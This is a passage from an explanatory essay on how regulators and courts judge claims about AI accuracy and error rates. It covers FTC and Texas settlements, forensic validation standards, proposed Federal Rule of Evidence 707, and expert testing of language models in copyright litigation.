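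Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in August 2025, bars it from claiming that its detectors are effective unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes the claim. The evidence must come from qualified people working objectively, with methods that their profession generally accepts as accurate. For any test it relies on, Workado must keep:

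- the protocol, and the reasons for choosing the methods and metrics;
- the test data, its sources and how much of it belongs to each category;
- an explanation of why the data suits the product's expected uses;
- records of how it kept training data out of the test;
- the statistical analysis, including confusion matrices, which are tables showing how often the tool was right and wrong for each type of text.

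These records would have exposed both problems with the 98.3% claim by showing that the test used only academic text and how the errors were split between human and AI-generated writing. According to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), the standard of evidence for AI performance claims is still developing but will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model.

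The FTC's order against Workado doesn't specify a minimum accuracy or sample size. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, but it declined, reasoning that the existing terms already guarded against unsupported claims. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) also describes a duty to post a statement about the supporting evidence on Workado's website. The final order omits this duty, although its definitions still refer to such a provision. The order therefore gives customers no right to see the test results.

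### Facial recognition: IntelliVision and Rite Aid

The FTC applied the same principle to claims about bias in its case against IntelliVision, whose order became final in January 2025. The company advertised its facial recognition software as free of racial and gender bias and among the most accurate on the market. The FTC alleged that it had no adequate evidence for either claim, and that its algorithms weren't among the hundred best in the US government's tests. IntelliVision also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, when it had used altered versions of images of about 100,000 people. The order requires the company to conduct competent testing before it makes claims about accuracy or differences between groups, and to keep records of the methods, the images and the number of people in them.

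The FTC didn't have to decide which measure of fairness to apply to IntelliVision's bias claim. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and later the FTC's chairman, wrote that the agency wasn't choosing a definition of bias. Because IntelliVision hadn't specified one, it needed evidence for every reasonable interpretation of its claim. A company can reduce the evidence it needs by advertising a narrower claim, such as equal false match rates for men and women at a stated setting.

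The FTC's case against Rite Aid, which the company settled in December 2023, was about using a model, not advertising one. The pharmacy chain had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to look for suspected shoplifters, and staff followed, searched or accused customers after false matches. The FTC called this an unfair practice. It alleged that Rite Aid hadn't tested the system's accuracy before using it, hadn't obtained test results from the suppliers, and didn't track false matches afterwards. In one five-day period, the system produced more than 900 alerts for a single person at over 130 stores across the country, so most of those alerts were clearly wrong even without a statistical test.

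Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted an FTC order that banned it from using facial recognition for security for five years. If it used such a system after that, it would have to test its accuracy before deployment and at least once a year, under conditions like those in its stores, and check whether errors varied by race, sex, age or disability. It would have to stop using the system if it couldn't control the risks. Rite Aid has since closed all its stores, so the order now matters mainly as an example of what the FTC once considered adequate testing.

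### Has the FTC retreated?

The FTC still requires evidence for accuracy claims, though it has retreated in some other areas. In December 2025 it cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could generate fake product reviews, after President Trump's AI Action Plan called for a review of FTC orders that burden innovation. The Rytr case concerned what customers might do with the tool, not whether it worked as advertised. According to the FTC, the commissioners approved the Workado order 3–0, and all three were Republicans.

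Now that the FTC has given up disparate impact cases, it is less likely to make companies like Rite Aid test for racial differences in error rates if they haven't advertised anything about bias. A company that advertises its model as unbiased still needs evidence for the claim.

### Texas and the claim of one error in 100,000

State attorneys general enforce similar laws. In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts summaries of patients' records. According to Troutman Pepper (2024), Pieces had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which are equal thresholds. At least four major Texas hospitals used its products.

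Texas alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate, but it appears not to have published a rate of its own. A regulator might be sceptical because supporting the claim would require a very large test. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 independent summaries and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000. At ten minutes each, that would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 people working for a year. If the reviewers noticed only 80% of severe errors, they would need to check 375,000 summaries. Pieces had enough summaries for such a test. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that it had generated more than 5.4 million.

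The definition of a severe error matters as much as the sample. Someone has to decide which errors are severe and whether to count them per summary or per sentence. If each summary has 20 sentences, one severe error per 5,000 summaries is the same as one per 100,000 sentences. A company could also count only the errors that remain after a doctor has corrected the draft, but that rate would measure the doctor's work as well as the software's.

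Under the settlement, Pieces must clearly explain what its advertised metrics mean, a requirement that covers all its advertising, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. It can instead have an independent auditor substantiate the figures, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Pieces denied wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. The agreement lasts five years and doesn't require the company to publish the tests behind that rate.

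## How low must an error rate be?

Texas didn't set a maximum error rate in its settlement with Pieces, and US courts haven't set one for expert evidence. Under *Daubert*, judges should consider a technique's "known or potential" error rate. Courts have admitted forensic methods that gave false positives several per cent of the time in at least one large study. An objection is usually stronger if nobody has measured the error rate under conditions like those of the case.

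### The model's errors and the test's errors

The model's error rate is how often it is wrong, such as the share of a chatbot's statements about people that are false. The test's error rate is how often an expert's method reaches the wrong conclusion about the model. *Daubert* applies to the expert's method. The two rates can differ widely, since an expert can run an excellent test on a chatbot that is wrong half the time.

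When a DNA program links a suspect to a gun, the program is the test, so there is only one error rate to consider. In an audit of a chatbot, the auditor's method is the test, and the chatbot is what is being tested.

Confusing the two rates can help either side. A developer might tell a court that its chatbot is wrong only 1% of the time, which has no bearing on whether the plaintiff's test for memorisation works. An auditor might report that a chatbot gave false answers 2% of the time without mentioning that the software that graded the answers also makes mistakes. Suppose the grader marks 1% of true answers as false and misses 20% of false ones. If t is the real share of false answers, the grader marks 0.8t + 0.01(1 − t) of all answers as false. If that share is 2%, t is about 1.3%, and about half the answers marked as false were true. If the grader had marked only 1% of answers as false,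 the chatbot might have made no errors.

### The 2016 report by the President's science advisers

Courts have much more experience with forensic methods than with audits of AI models. In September 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) published *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, a review led by Eric Lander. It assessed methods for comparing traces from a crime scene, such as fingerprints, bullets and mixed DNA, with samples from a suspect.

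For methods that rely on an examiner's judgment, PCAST wanted "black-box" studies, in which many examiners compare samples and only the researchers know the right answers. The samples had to resemble those in real casework, and people with no stake in the outcome had to run the studies. PCAST also wanted experts to give the court both the observed false positive rate and its upper 95% confidence limit.

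| Study | False positives among definite answers | Observed rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, fingerprints | 6 of 3,628 | 0.17% | 0.33% (1 in 306) |
| Miami-Dade police, fingerprints | 42 of 995 | 4.2% | 5.4% (1 in 18) |
| Ames Laboratory, cartridge cases | 22 of 1,443 | 1.5% | 2.2% (1 in 46) |

The observed rates depend on what counts as an error. Thirty-five of the 42 Miami-Dade errors may have been clerical, and leaving them out lowers the upper limit to 1.4%. But clerical errors also happen in real cases, and they harm an innocent suspect just as much as other errors do.

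PCAST judged fingerprint analysis valid as long as juries heard how often it goes wrong. It didn't say the same of firearms analysis because only one well-designed study of it existed, even though that study, Ames, found a lower error rate than the Miami-Dade fingerprint study. So the amount of evidence mattered more than the error rate. PCAST also wrote that a reliable method's false positive rate should be under 5%, and perhaps much lower depending on its use, but no court has to follow that figure.

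Prosecutors rejected much of the report. Attorney General Loretta Lynch said the Justice Department would not adopt its recommendations on admissibility, and the National District Attorneys Association accused PCAST of usurping the courts' role. In a longer reply in January 2021, the department denied that the kind of study PCAST recommended was the only way to validate a method or establish an error rate. Prosecutors also objected that an average error rate across many examiners isn't the chance that one examiner erred in a particular case. They are right, and that is a reason to measure how errors vary with the examiner and the quality of the sample, but it doesn't justify giving the jury no error rate at all.

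A court can also admit a method but restrict what the expert may conclude from it. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court ruled that a firearms examiner could testify that marks on bullets were consistent with the defendant's gun, but not that the bullets came from it. A judge could limit an expert's conclusions about an AI model in the same way.

### DNA mixtures and *Gissantaner*

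When several people have handled a gun, their DNA mixes. Programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele calculate how much more probable the laboratory's data would be if the suspect were one of the contributors than if he weren't. This likelihood ratio is the same quantity that updates the odds in Bayes' rule. In 2016 PCAST found these programs promising, but considered them established only for mixtures of up to three people in which the minor contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. It noted that the programs' developers had carried out most of the studies.

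*United States v. Gissantaner* tested those limits. Police in Michigan found a pistol in the home of Daniel Gissantaner, whose criminal record barred him from having one. STRmix analysed DNA from three people on the gun and reported that the data were 49 million times more likely if he had contributed than if he had not. The contributor matched to him had supplied only 7% of the DNA. The trial judge excluded the result, but a federal appeals court reversed that ruling in March 2021. On error rates, the court cited a study of 300,000 people known not to have contributed to the mixtures. STRmix correctly excluded 99.1% of them, and most of the false inclusions had low likelihood ratios.

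The 0.9% rate includes false inclusions that the program supported only weakly, so it greatly overstates the chance that an innocent person would score 49 million. If the program's probabilities are right, the average likelihood ratio among people who didn't contribute is 1, so at most one in 49 million of them can score 49 million or more. But the study can't confirm a rate that low. Even if all 300,000 comparisons were independent and none came near 49 million, the rule of three would show only that such errors happen less than once in 100,000. Getting from there to one in 49 million, a further factor of 490, depends on the program's assumptions about DNA.

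Two programs can also disagree about the same sample. In a 2016 New York murder case, TrueAllele gave an inconclusive result on DNA from under the victim's fingernails, while STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of about 300,000 against the defendant, Nicholas Hillary. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the state's laboratory hadn't validated the program for its own use, and Hillary was acquitted.

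STRmix's developers answered PCAST in 2018 with a study of 2,825 mixtures from 31 laboratories. But in a 2021 draft review, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency, found too little public data for outsiders to assess how reliable DNA mixture analysis is.

These disputes closely resemble a problem with tests of whether a text was in a model's training data. Such tests detect repeated texts much more easily than texts that appeared once, so an expert who validated a test on repeated texts shouldn't apply the result to an obscure novel that may have appeared only once.

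### Face recognition

An error rate for face recognition means little without the number of faces searched. The National Physical Laboratory's 2023 report on British police software gave a false alert rate of about 1 in 60,000 passers-by with a watchlist of 1,000 people, and 1 in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000. The software compares each passer-by with everyone on the list, so a list ten times as long creates about ten times as many chances for a false match. If a program makes one false match per million comparisons, a search of 50 million driving licence photos will return about 50 innocent people.

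The rate can also differ greatly between groups. In December 2025 the laboratory reported on a different program, which British police used to search their national database of photos. At one setting its false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, so an overall average would not fairly describe the risk to any of these groups.

American judges seldom have to assess error rates for face recognition, because police usually treat a match as a lead and prosecutors present other evidence at trial. But the other evidence may depend on the match. In a Detroit theft case, software wrongly matched blurred shop video to Robert Williams's old licence photo. A security contractor who hadn't seen the theft then picked him out of a set of photos, and police arrested him in January 2020. The city's police chief later estimated that the software would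 misidentify people about 96% of the time if officers used it alone. Laboratory tests with clear photos give far lower error rates, but they don't measure how often the software is wrong with blurred video like that used in Williams's case.

### What validation costs

PCAST's upper limits make it expensive to claim a low error rate. A test with no false positives in 100 independent trials supports only the claim that its rate is below 3%. One false positive raises the number of trials needed by more than half:

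| Claim to support | Trials needed with no false positives | Trials needed with one |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | about 100 | about 160 |
| Below 1% | about 300 | about 470 |
| Below 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| Below 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

A good method can easily fail such a validation. A test with a true false positive rate of 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a mistake. To have a reasonable chance of proving that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs either a much better test or many more trials. Developers are therefore tempted to stop testing as soon as the results look good, so they should fix the number of trials beforehand.

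Each trial also needs a case in which the right answer is known. Such cases are easy to get when testing whether a chatbot's output copies an article. A person who takes two minutes to check each output can check 3,000 in 100 hours. They are prohibitively expensive for a membership test, which is meant to detect whether a model was trained on a disputed book, because each trial of the false positive rate would require training a new model without the book. A test that uses a randomly chosen canary doesn't need these trials, because the random draw determines its false positive rate.

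### Proposed Rule 707

The federal evidence committee had a chance to say more about error rates when it drafted a new rule on AI. Its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, gives the reasons for the rule in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). An AI system may be unreliable for reasons hidden inside the program, and a lawyer can't cross-examine it. Rule 702 requires an expert who relies on the system to show that it is reliable. But the rule doesn't clearly apply if a party offers the output with only a written certification, or through a witness who merely "pressed the button".

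The committee published a proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. According to National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025), "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements if the same conclusion from a witness would have to. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments.

The rule would therefore change little for most tests of AI models. An expert who prompts a chatbot 10,000 times and testifies about the results must already satisfy Rule 702, even if another AI system graded the outputs. The new rule would matter if a publisher, without an expert witness, submitted a commercial program's report that a model was "92% likely" to have trained on a book. A chatbot's copy of a news article would normally fall outside both rules, because the publisher would offer it to show what the chatbot did, not as an expert opinion.

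The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline in February 2026. Only three supported the draft as it stood, while 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The main arguments were about whether the rule was needed, what it covered and whether it would backfire:

- The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association wrote that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. At the committee's May meeting, a federal public defender distinguished between software that copies a phone's contents, which may need no expert, and software that infers relationships from them. The Justice Department said that the problem had yet to appear in court and that judges could already handle it.
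- Many thought "machine-generated" was far too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal group that opposed the draft, pointed out that the term could cover an ordinary computer printout.
- The same group predicted in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the draft would encourage unreliable evidence. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered critics who feared that the rule would let in AI evidence without an expert. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, she wrote that "the status quo already allows this."
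- One comment, quoted in a packet of hearing testimony from the U.S. Courts, asked for standards written for machines, on the ground that Rule 702 uses "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses".

Roth has the stronger argument about backfiring, because a party that can already offer such evidence without proving it reliable gains nothing from a rule that requires proof. As the committee recognised, the request for separate standards has a serious drawback, because the same output would face one test when an expert presented it and another when no expert did.

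On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. Instead, it revised the draft for further study, replacing "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and dropping the exemption for simple instruments. Under the new draft, the party offering the evidence would have to give notice and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could rely on other proof.

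The draft note accompanying the revised text says that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that its reliability hasn't been proved. But the party offering the result may overcome this by showing, through an expert, how developers trained the system and that validation studies found "a low rate of error". The note doesn't define "low", but it tells judges to ask whether the validation resembled the case at hand and whether anyone independent of the developer had evaluated the system. PCAST asked for something similar ten years earlier.

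Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that the rule was already more than three years from taking effect before the next meeting. The committee held its planned mini-conference with outside experts in Boston on 15 October. It was also considering a rule on deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or images offered as genuine. Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026) reports that an OpenAI policy counsel told the meeting she didn't expect science to produce a way to detect AI-generated images. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that of 931 federal judges who answered a survey, only 15 had seen a party challenge evidence as a deepfake.

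The committee appears not to have announced a decision on Rule 707 by early December 2026. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, already treats the rule as dead. The hearsay rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what other people told them, and in an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), he proposes extending it to witnesses who repeat an AI system's output. He agrees with the committee that experts must already prove their AI tools are reliable.

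### England's presumption that computers work

English courts start from the opposite position to Rule 702, presuming that a machine was in working order unless there is evidence to the contrary. From 1984, anyone offering a computer record in a criminal case had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, after the Law Commission, an official law reform body, advised that it was impractical, and courts returned to the older presumption.

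This put a heavy burden on people who ran local post offices. The Horizon accounting system showed money missing from their branches, and courts convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud or false accounting. To challenge the records, a defendant needed evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the information about known bugs. In December 2019, in *Bates v. Post Office*, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The judge also rejected a calculation by the Post Office's expert that the bugs could explain little of the claimants' losses. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and an Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

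A low error rate could not have justified the prosecutions by itself. Suppose 10,000 branches each produce one account a month and a bug creates a false shortfall in one account in 10,000. Then 99.99% of accounts are free of the bug's errors, but there are still 12 false shortfalls a year. If dishonest managers cause another 24, a third of the shortfalls that investigators see are false. This share is far higher than one in 10,000 because prosecutors select accounts that show missing money, and the errors are concentrated there.

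In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a review of the presumption in criminal cases. Like the American committee, the ministry had to decide what counts as computer evidence, and it proposed leaving routine material such as text messages and photographs out of the definition.

Reforming the presumption would solve only part of the problem for AI. A face recognition program that picks the wrong man may be working as its developers intended, so proof that it didn't malfunction wouldn't show that the match was reliable. English judges can consider the margin of uncertainty in a method's results when they decide whether to admit expert evidence in a criminal case, but they have no numerical limit either.

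### Should the limit depend on the stakes?

A false conviction is usually worse than a wrong award of damages, so it seems natural to demand a lower error rate in a criminal trial. A published limit would also give developers a target and make rulings more consistent. The difficulty is that the right limit depends on the other evidence as well as on the stakes. Take a test that correctly identifies 60% of true cases. Bayes' rule gives the highest false positive rate at which a match would still raise the probability to a chosen level:

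| Probability before the test | Highest rate for a result above 50% | Highest rate for a result above 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.61% | 0.032% |
| 10% | 6.7% | 0.35% |
| 50% | 60% | 3.2% |

The 50% column corresponds to the usual civil burden of proof. "Beyond a reasonable doubt" has no numerical definition in law, so 95% is only an illustration, and many people would want a higher figure. For each starting probability, the stricter standard lowers the permitted false positive rate by a factor of about 19. Reducing the starting probability from 50% to 1% has a larger effect, lowering the permitted rate by a factor of 99. In a civil case that starts at even odds, a match from any test that is better than guessing is enough to raise the probability above 50%. If the match is almost the only evidence, the party offering it might need about 9,400 trials without a false positive to support the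 0.032% rate.

A test's designer can't know what other evidence a future case will contain, and the judge ruling on admissibility may not know all of it yet. A fixed maximum error rate would also exclude weak evidence that becomes strong in combination. For example, two independent findings that each multiply the odds by 4 together multiply them by 16. Rule 702 uses the same words for civil and criminal cases, and the higher burden of proof in criminal cases already requires the jury to have stronger evidence before it convicts.

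But judges shouldn't leave everything to cross-examination. A defence lawyer can ask a fingerprint examiner about 42 errors in 995 comparisons, but questioning can't produce a validation study that nobody carried out. Judges should therefore insist on an error rate measured in conditions close to those of the case, along with its upper limit. An expert whose test made no mistakes in 100 trials could then testify to a false positive rate below 3%, but not that the test never errs. In a criminal case, a judge can go further and exclude evidence under Rule 403 if the risk that it will mislead the jury or cause unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value.

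Outside the courtroom, people can sensibly limit how they use a result according to what is at stake. A program that returns 50 innocent people from a database of 50 million may still be useful for narrowing an investigation, but it would be a terrible basis for arresting any of them. In its 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on a face recognition match alone.

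## How have courts treated the experts who test AI models?

No US court appears to have decided yet whether an expert's test for memorisation is reliable enough to admit as evidence. The first ruling may come in *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, where the defendants want to exclude an expert who used ChatGPT to judge whether another model had memorised authors' works. In other cases, judges have faulted experts for citing sources that a chatbot invented, but those rulings have little to do with how to test a model.

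The rulings in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a dispute over a legal search tool, also left the question open. In *Memorandum Opinion*, Bibas (2023) considered six motions to exclude experts, excluded part of one expert's testimony, and put off the motions about damages and the similarity of the works until trial. In August 2024 a Delaware judge largely admitted the experts in an AI copyright suit, apparently the same one. According to Law360's *Expert Testimony In AI Copyright Suit Largely Admitted By Judge* (2024), the main exclusion was of a defence expert whose opinions on lost profits relied on simplified data and hypothetical income.

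### The Mosaic dispute

The Mosaic authors are suing MosaicML, which released the MPT models, and Databricks, which bought the company in 2023. Judge Breyer has since let them pursue a new claim that Databricks copied their books while developing DBRX, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World. MosaicML admits downloading Books3, so the authors don't need a test of the model to show that the company had the collection. They want the test to support a further claim that a model memorised their works.

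In July 2026 the defendants argued that language models are too limited for the testing that the authors' expert witness did with one, and that prompting ChatGPT and "parroting" its outputs doesn't make someone an expert (Mealey's, *Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert* (2026)). The authors replied in August that their witness is an expert in training and using language models and easily clears a low bar for admissibility. Mealey's summarises his opinion as being that the model memorises authors' "styles and works". The authors see no reason to exclude that opinion merely because he used a language model for the testing.

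The defendants' point about qualifications is the weaker one. Chemists routinely testify about results from machines, and someone who understands language models is better placed than most people to use one as an instrument. But a chemist can show how often the machine gives the right result for known samples. If the authors' expert can't do the same for ChatGPT, his experience won't make up for that under Rule 702. The authors' "low bar" argument also fits poorly with the 2023 amendment to that rule.

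His conclusion about style raises another problem, because copyright protects an author's expression but not a style. A model can imitate a novelist's short sentences and gloomy detectives without retaining any passage. If ChatGPT scored style and copying together, a high score might mostly reflect something the law doesn't protect. The expert doesn't need ChatGPT to measure verbatim copying, since a simple program can count matching words and anyone can repeat the count. Scoring by a model like ChatGPT is most useful for passages that the tested model has reworded.

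Judges have reacted differently to experts who used a chatbot only as a check. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), a case about an axe, the expert had finished his report before he asked ChatGPT how best to attach a hammer head to a handle. The answer matched his opinion, and the court found "little risk" that asking had impaired his judgment, according to Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert's Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design*. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York trust dispute, an expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to check a damages calculation but couldn't recall his prompt. The judge tried a similar question on several court computers and got slightly different answers, from about $948,000 to $951,000. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) describes his ruling that lawyers must disclose such use and that the evidence should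 go through a *Frye* hearing before it is admitted. *Ferlito* won't support Mosaic much if Mosaic uses ChatGPT's verdicts as the measurement itself rather than as a check.

Judge Breyer will hold a video hearing on 18 December 2026 on motions to exclude two witnesses, Shawn Shan and Mark Seeley, and on both sides' requests for summary judgment, according to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026).

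### How to validate an automated judge

To validate an automated judge, an expert needs a set of outputs that people have already checked. At least two raters should mark each output as copied or not under a written definition, without knowing which model produced it. The expert can then compare the automated judge with them. Here is an invented example with 1,000 outputs:

| | Raters found copying | Raters found none |
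|---|---|---|
| Automated judge found copying | 40 | 95 |
| Automated judge found none | 10 | 855 |

The automated judge agrees with the raters on 89.5% of the outputs, which sounds good. But a program that always answered "no copying" would agree on 95%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

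The raters found copying in 5% of the outputs and the automated judge in 13.5%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.05 × 0.135 + 0.95 × 0.865, or about 83%. Kappa is 0.39, while the program that always answers no scores zero. A court would learn more from the two error rates. The automated judge misses 20% of the copies and wrongly flags 10% of the other outputs, so only 30% of the outputs it flags are copies. Because the set contains only 50 copies, the 95% interval for the share of copies it catches is wide, from about 67% to 89%.

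Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), found that when choosing the better of two chatbot answers, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, GPT-4 kept the same verdict only 65% of the time with the default prompt. Choosing the better answer is a different task from recognising a copied passage, so a good result on one wouldn't show that a model is reliable at the other.

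The expert should also choose the prompt and the exact version of the automated judge before seeing any results. Otherwise the expert could try ten prompts and report the one that finds the most copying. ChatGPT changes often and OpenAI retires old models, so the other side may be unable to repeat the test a year later unless the expert used a dated version and saved every answer.

Running each question several times shows whether the automated judge's verdicts are consistent. If each run had an independent 10% chance of error, a majority of five runs would be wrong less than 1% of the time. But if the judge uses the wrong criterion for copying, it will probably make the same mistake in all five. One likely mistake is labelling an ordinary summary as memorised because it mentions a famous character. The expert can check for this by having the judge also assess outputs about the same books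 from a model that never trained on them.

It may be too late to add such a study in the Mosaic case. The U.S. District Court's *Amended Scheduling Order In Re Mosaic LLM Litigation* (2025) required the parties to serve opening expert reports by 23 February 2026 and closed expert discovery on 11 May.

### The market study the authors gave up

In the New York litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft, Judge Stein struck a supplemental report by the authors' expert Michael Lasinski on 6 October 2026. He also barred the authors in the class cases from relying on a study of AI-written books that another of their experts, Tuhin Chakrabarty, had co-written. PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026) explains that he granted the motion "without opposition", because the authors had said four days earlier that they would no longer rely on the study. OpenAI and Microsoft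 had argued that the authors' lawyers funded it, which the authors and the researchers denied in sworn declarations. Judge Stein didn't base his decision on timing or method, resolve the funding dispute, or rule on other evidence of market harm, so other courts can't use the order to judge whether such a study is reliable.

Timing could still have been a serious objection, because the study came out in July 2026 and the Authors Guild says expert discovery in the case ended that summer. A law firm that represents authors in both cases filed a similar notice about the study in the Mosaic case.

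In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria wrote that AI-generated books might harm authors by flooding the market, and that this could defeat a fair use defence, but the authors suing Meta had given him no good evidence of such harm. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) set out to measure the effect in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*. Their final sample was 14,419 e-books, drawn at random from self-published genre fiction released on Amazon from January 2023 to March 2026 and stratified by genre and release date. They ran the full text of each book through Pangram, an AI detector, and matched the books to daily sales. They classed a book as having "substantial AI text" if Pangram flagged more than 25% of its text windows.

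Those books made up 20% of the sample but earned only 11.3% of the revenue in the first 90 days after release. Their share of all sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026. Over roughly the same period, the number of books with sales in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by more than half.

That last comparison is weaker than it looks because the sample contains no books from before 2023, so its first quarter covers only new releases. Even if authors had released the same number of books every quarter, the total number in the sample would have been 13 times as high by early 2026. Older books usually sell less than new ones, so revenue per book would probably have fallen even without AI.

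Chakrabarty and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the revenue that books released in 2023 and 2025 earned in their first 90 days. Revenue per selling book fell in six of eight genres. It fell in seven of eight for books with no detected AI text, so poorly selling AI books lowering the average don't fully explain the decline. For these books, revenue rose only in fantasy and horror, by 35%, and AI reached that genre latest and least.

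This is fairly good evidence of a pattern but not of its cause, and the researchers call their comparisons associational. One genre could differ from seven others for many reasons. If more people wrote without AI, the same readers would also be divided among more books. And if successful authors began using AI, they would leave the "no AI text" group, lowering its average even if no author's sales fell.

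The detector's errors matter less, at least for the main category. Pangram's reported false positive rate is 0.04%. If that rate applied independently to each of a novel's 200 windows, about 8% of fully human novels would have at least one window flagged and lose their "no AI text" label. But practically none would have 50 windows flagged and count as substantially AI.

The researchers also looked for rare phrases that appear in at most five other books and nowhere in a large sample of the web. Among the 50 top earners in each group, these phrases made up 45.0% of the text in books with substantial AI text and 37.7% in books without any. Among the 200 top-selling AI books, a tenfold increase in revenue was associated with 7.6 more percentage points of overlap, a statistically significant trend. The trend for books without AI text was 1.1 points and wasn't significant. The difference between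 the two trends wasn't significant at the usual threshold either (p = 0.063). The measure also can't show that a model copied any particular book.

The study's sample would also have limited its use as evidence in court. Nearly all the books in it were self-published, while plaintiffs such as John Grisham and Jonathan Franzen sell through traditional publishers. The study doesn't identify which company's model wrote the AI text, or show whether a model trained without the plaintiffs' books could have written it just as well.

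### Experts who trusted a chatbot

Some experts have damaged their own side's case by using AI carelessly. The best-known example is *Kohls v. Ellison*, a challenge to a Minnesota law against election deepfakes. The state offered a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation. He had used GPT-4o while drafting it, and it cited two articles that didn't exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration and refused to let the state file a corrected one. She found his explanation plausible but wrote that citing fake sources "shatters his credibility with this Court". Greenberg Traurig notes that she faulted him for failing to check what the AI produced, not for using it in his research. She still denied the challengers' request to block the law, on other grounds.

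In *Concord v. Anthropic*, Olivia Chen's declaration for Anthropic on how many Claude conversations to sample contained an incorrect citation to a real article. *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (Dukanovic, 2025) gives the account of Anthropic's lawyers. A colleague had found the article with a Google search, and Dukanovic gave Claude the link and asked for a formatted citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors. The lawyers' check missed this, along with two smaller errors from the same process. Dukanovic called it "an embarrassing and unintentional mistake" and said that Chen had read the correct article and that it supported her testimony.

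Judge van Keulen struck the paragraph and wrote that the error undermined the credibility of the whole declaration. She had other reasons for ordering a larger sample than Anthropic had proposed, but the lost credibility counted against the company even though its statistical argument was respectable.

Courts should treat these two errors differently, because a wrong title doesn't weaken the support a real article gives an opinion, while an invented article gives none. But a judge who can't follow every technical argument may reasonably use the citations to estimate how careful the expert was in the rest of the work.

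Not every judge excludes an expert whose report contains citations that AI invented. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog mostly by law professors, describes a ruling on one such expert, a toxicologist named Dr Sawyer. The ruling admitted his opinions as "otherwise the product of reliable scientific methodology" and left the citations for cross-examination. The defendants appealed to the district judge, who found the appeal moot because they had already won the case. Admitting an expert's opinions makes sense if they stand without the invented sources, but a judge has to establish that first.

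In *Khoury v. Intermountain Health Care*, a Utah medical billing case, ChatGPT generated the plaintiff's expert report. The plaintiff's lawyers learned this only when the other side questioned the expert under oath, and they immediately asked to replace him, according to Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025).

### Can courts make experts less partisan?

Even careful experts may favour the side that hires them. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues tested this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid about 100 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the risk posed by the same offenders. Those who believed they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who believed they worked for the defence, and the gap was larger on the scale that required more judgment. This is another reason to settle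 the prompts and thresholds for a model test in advance.

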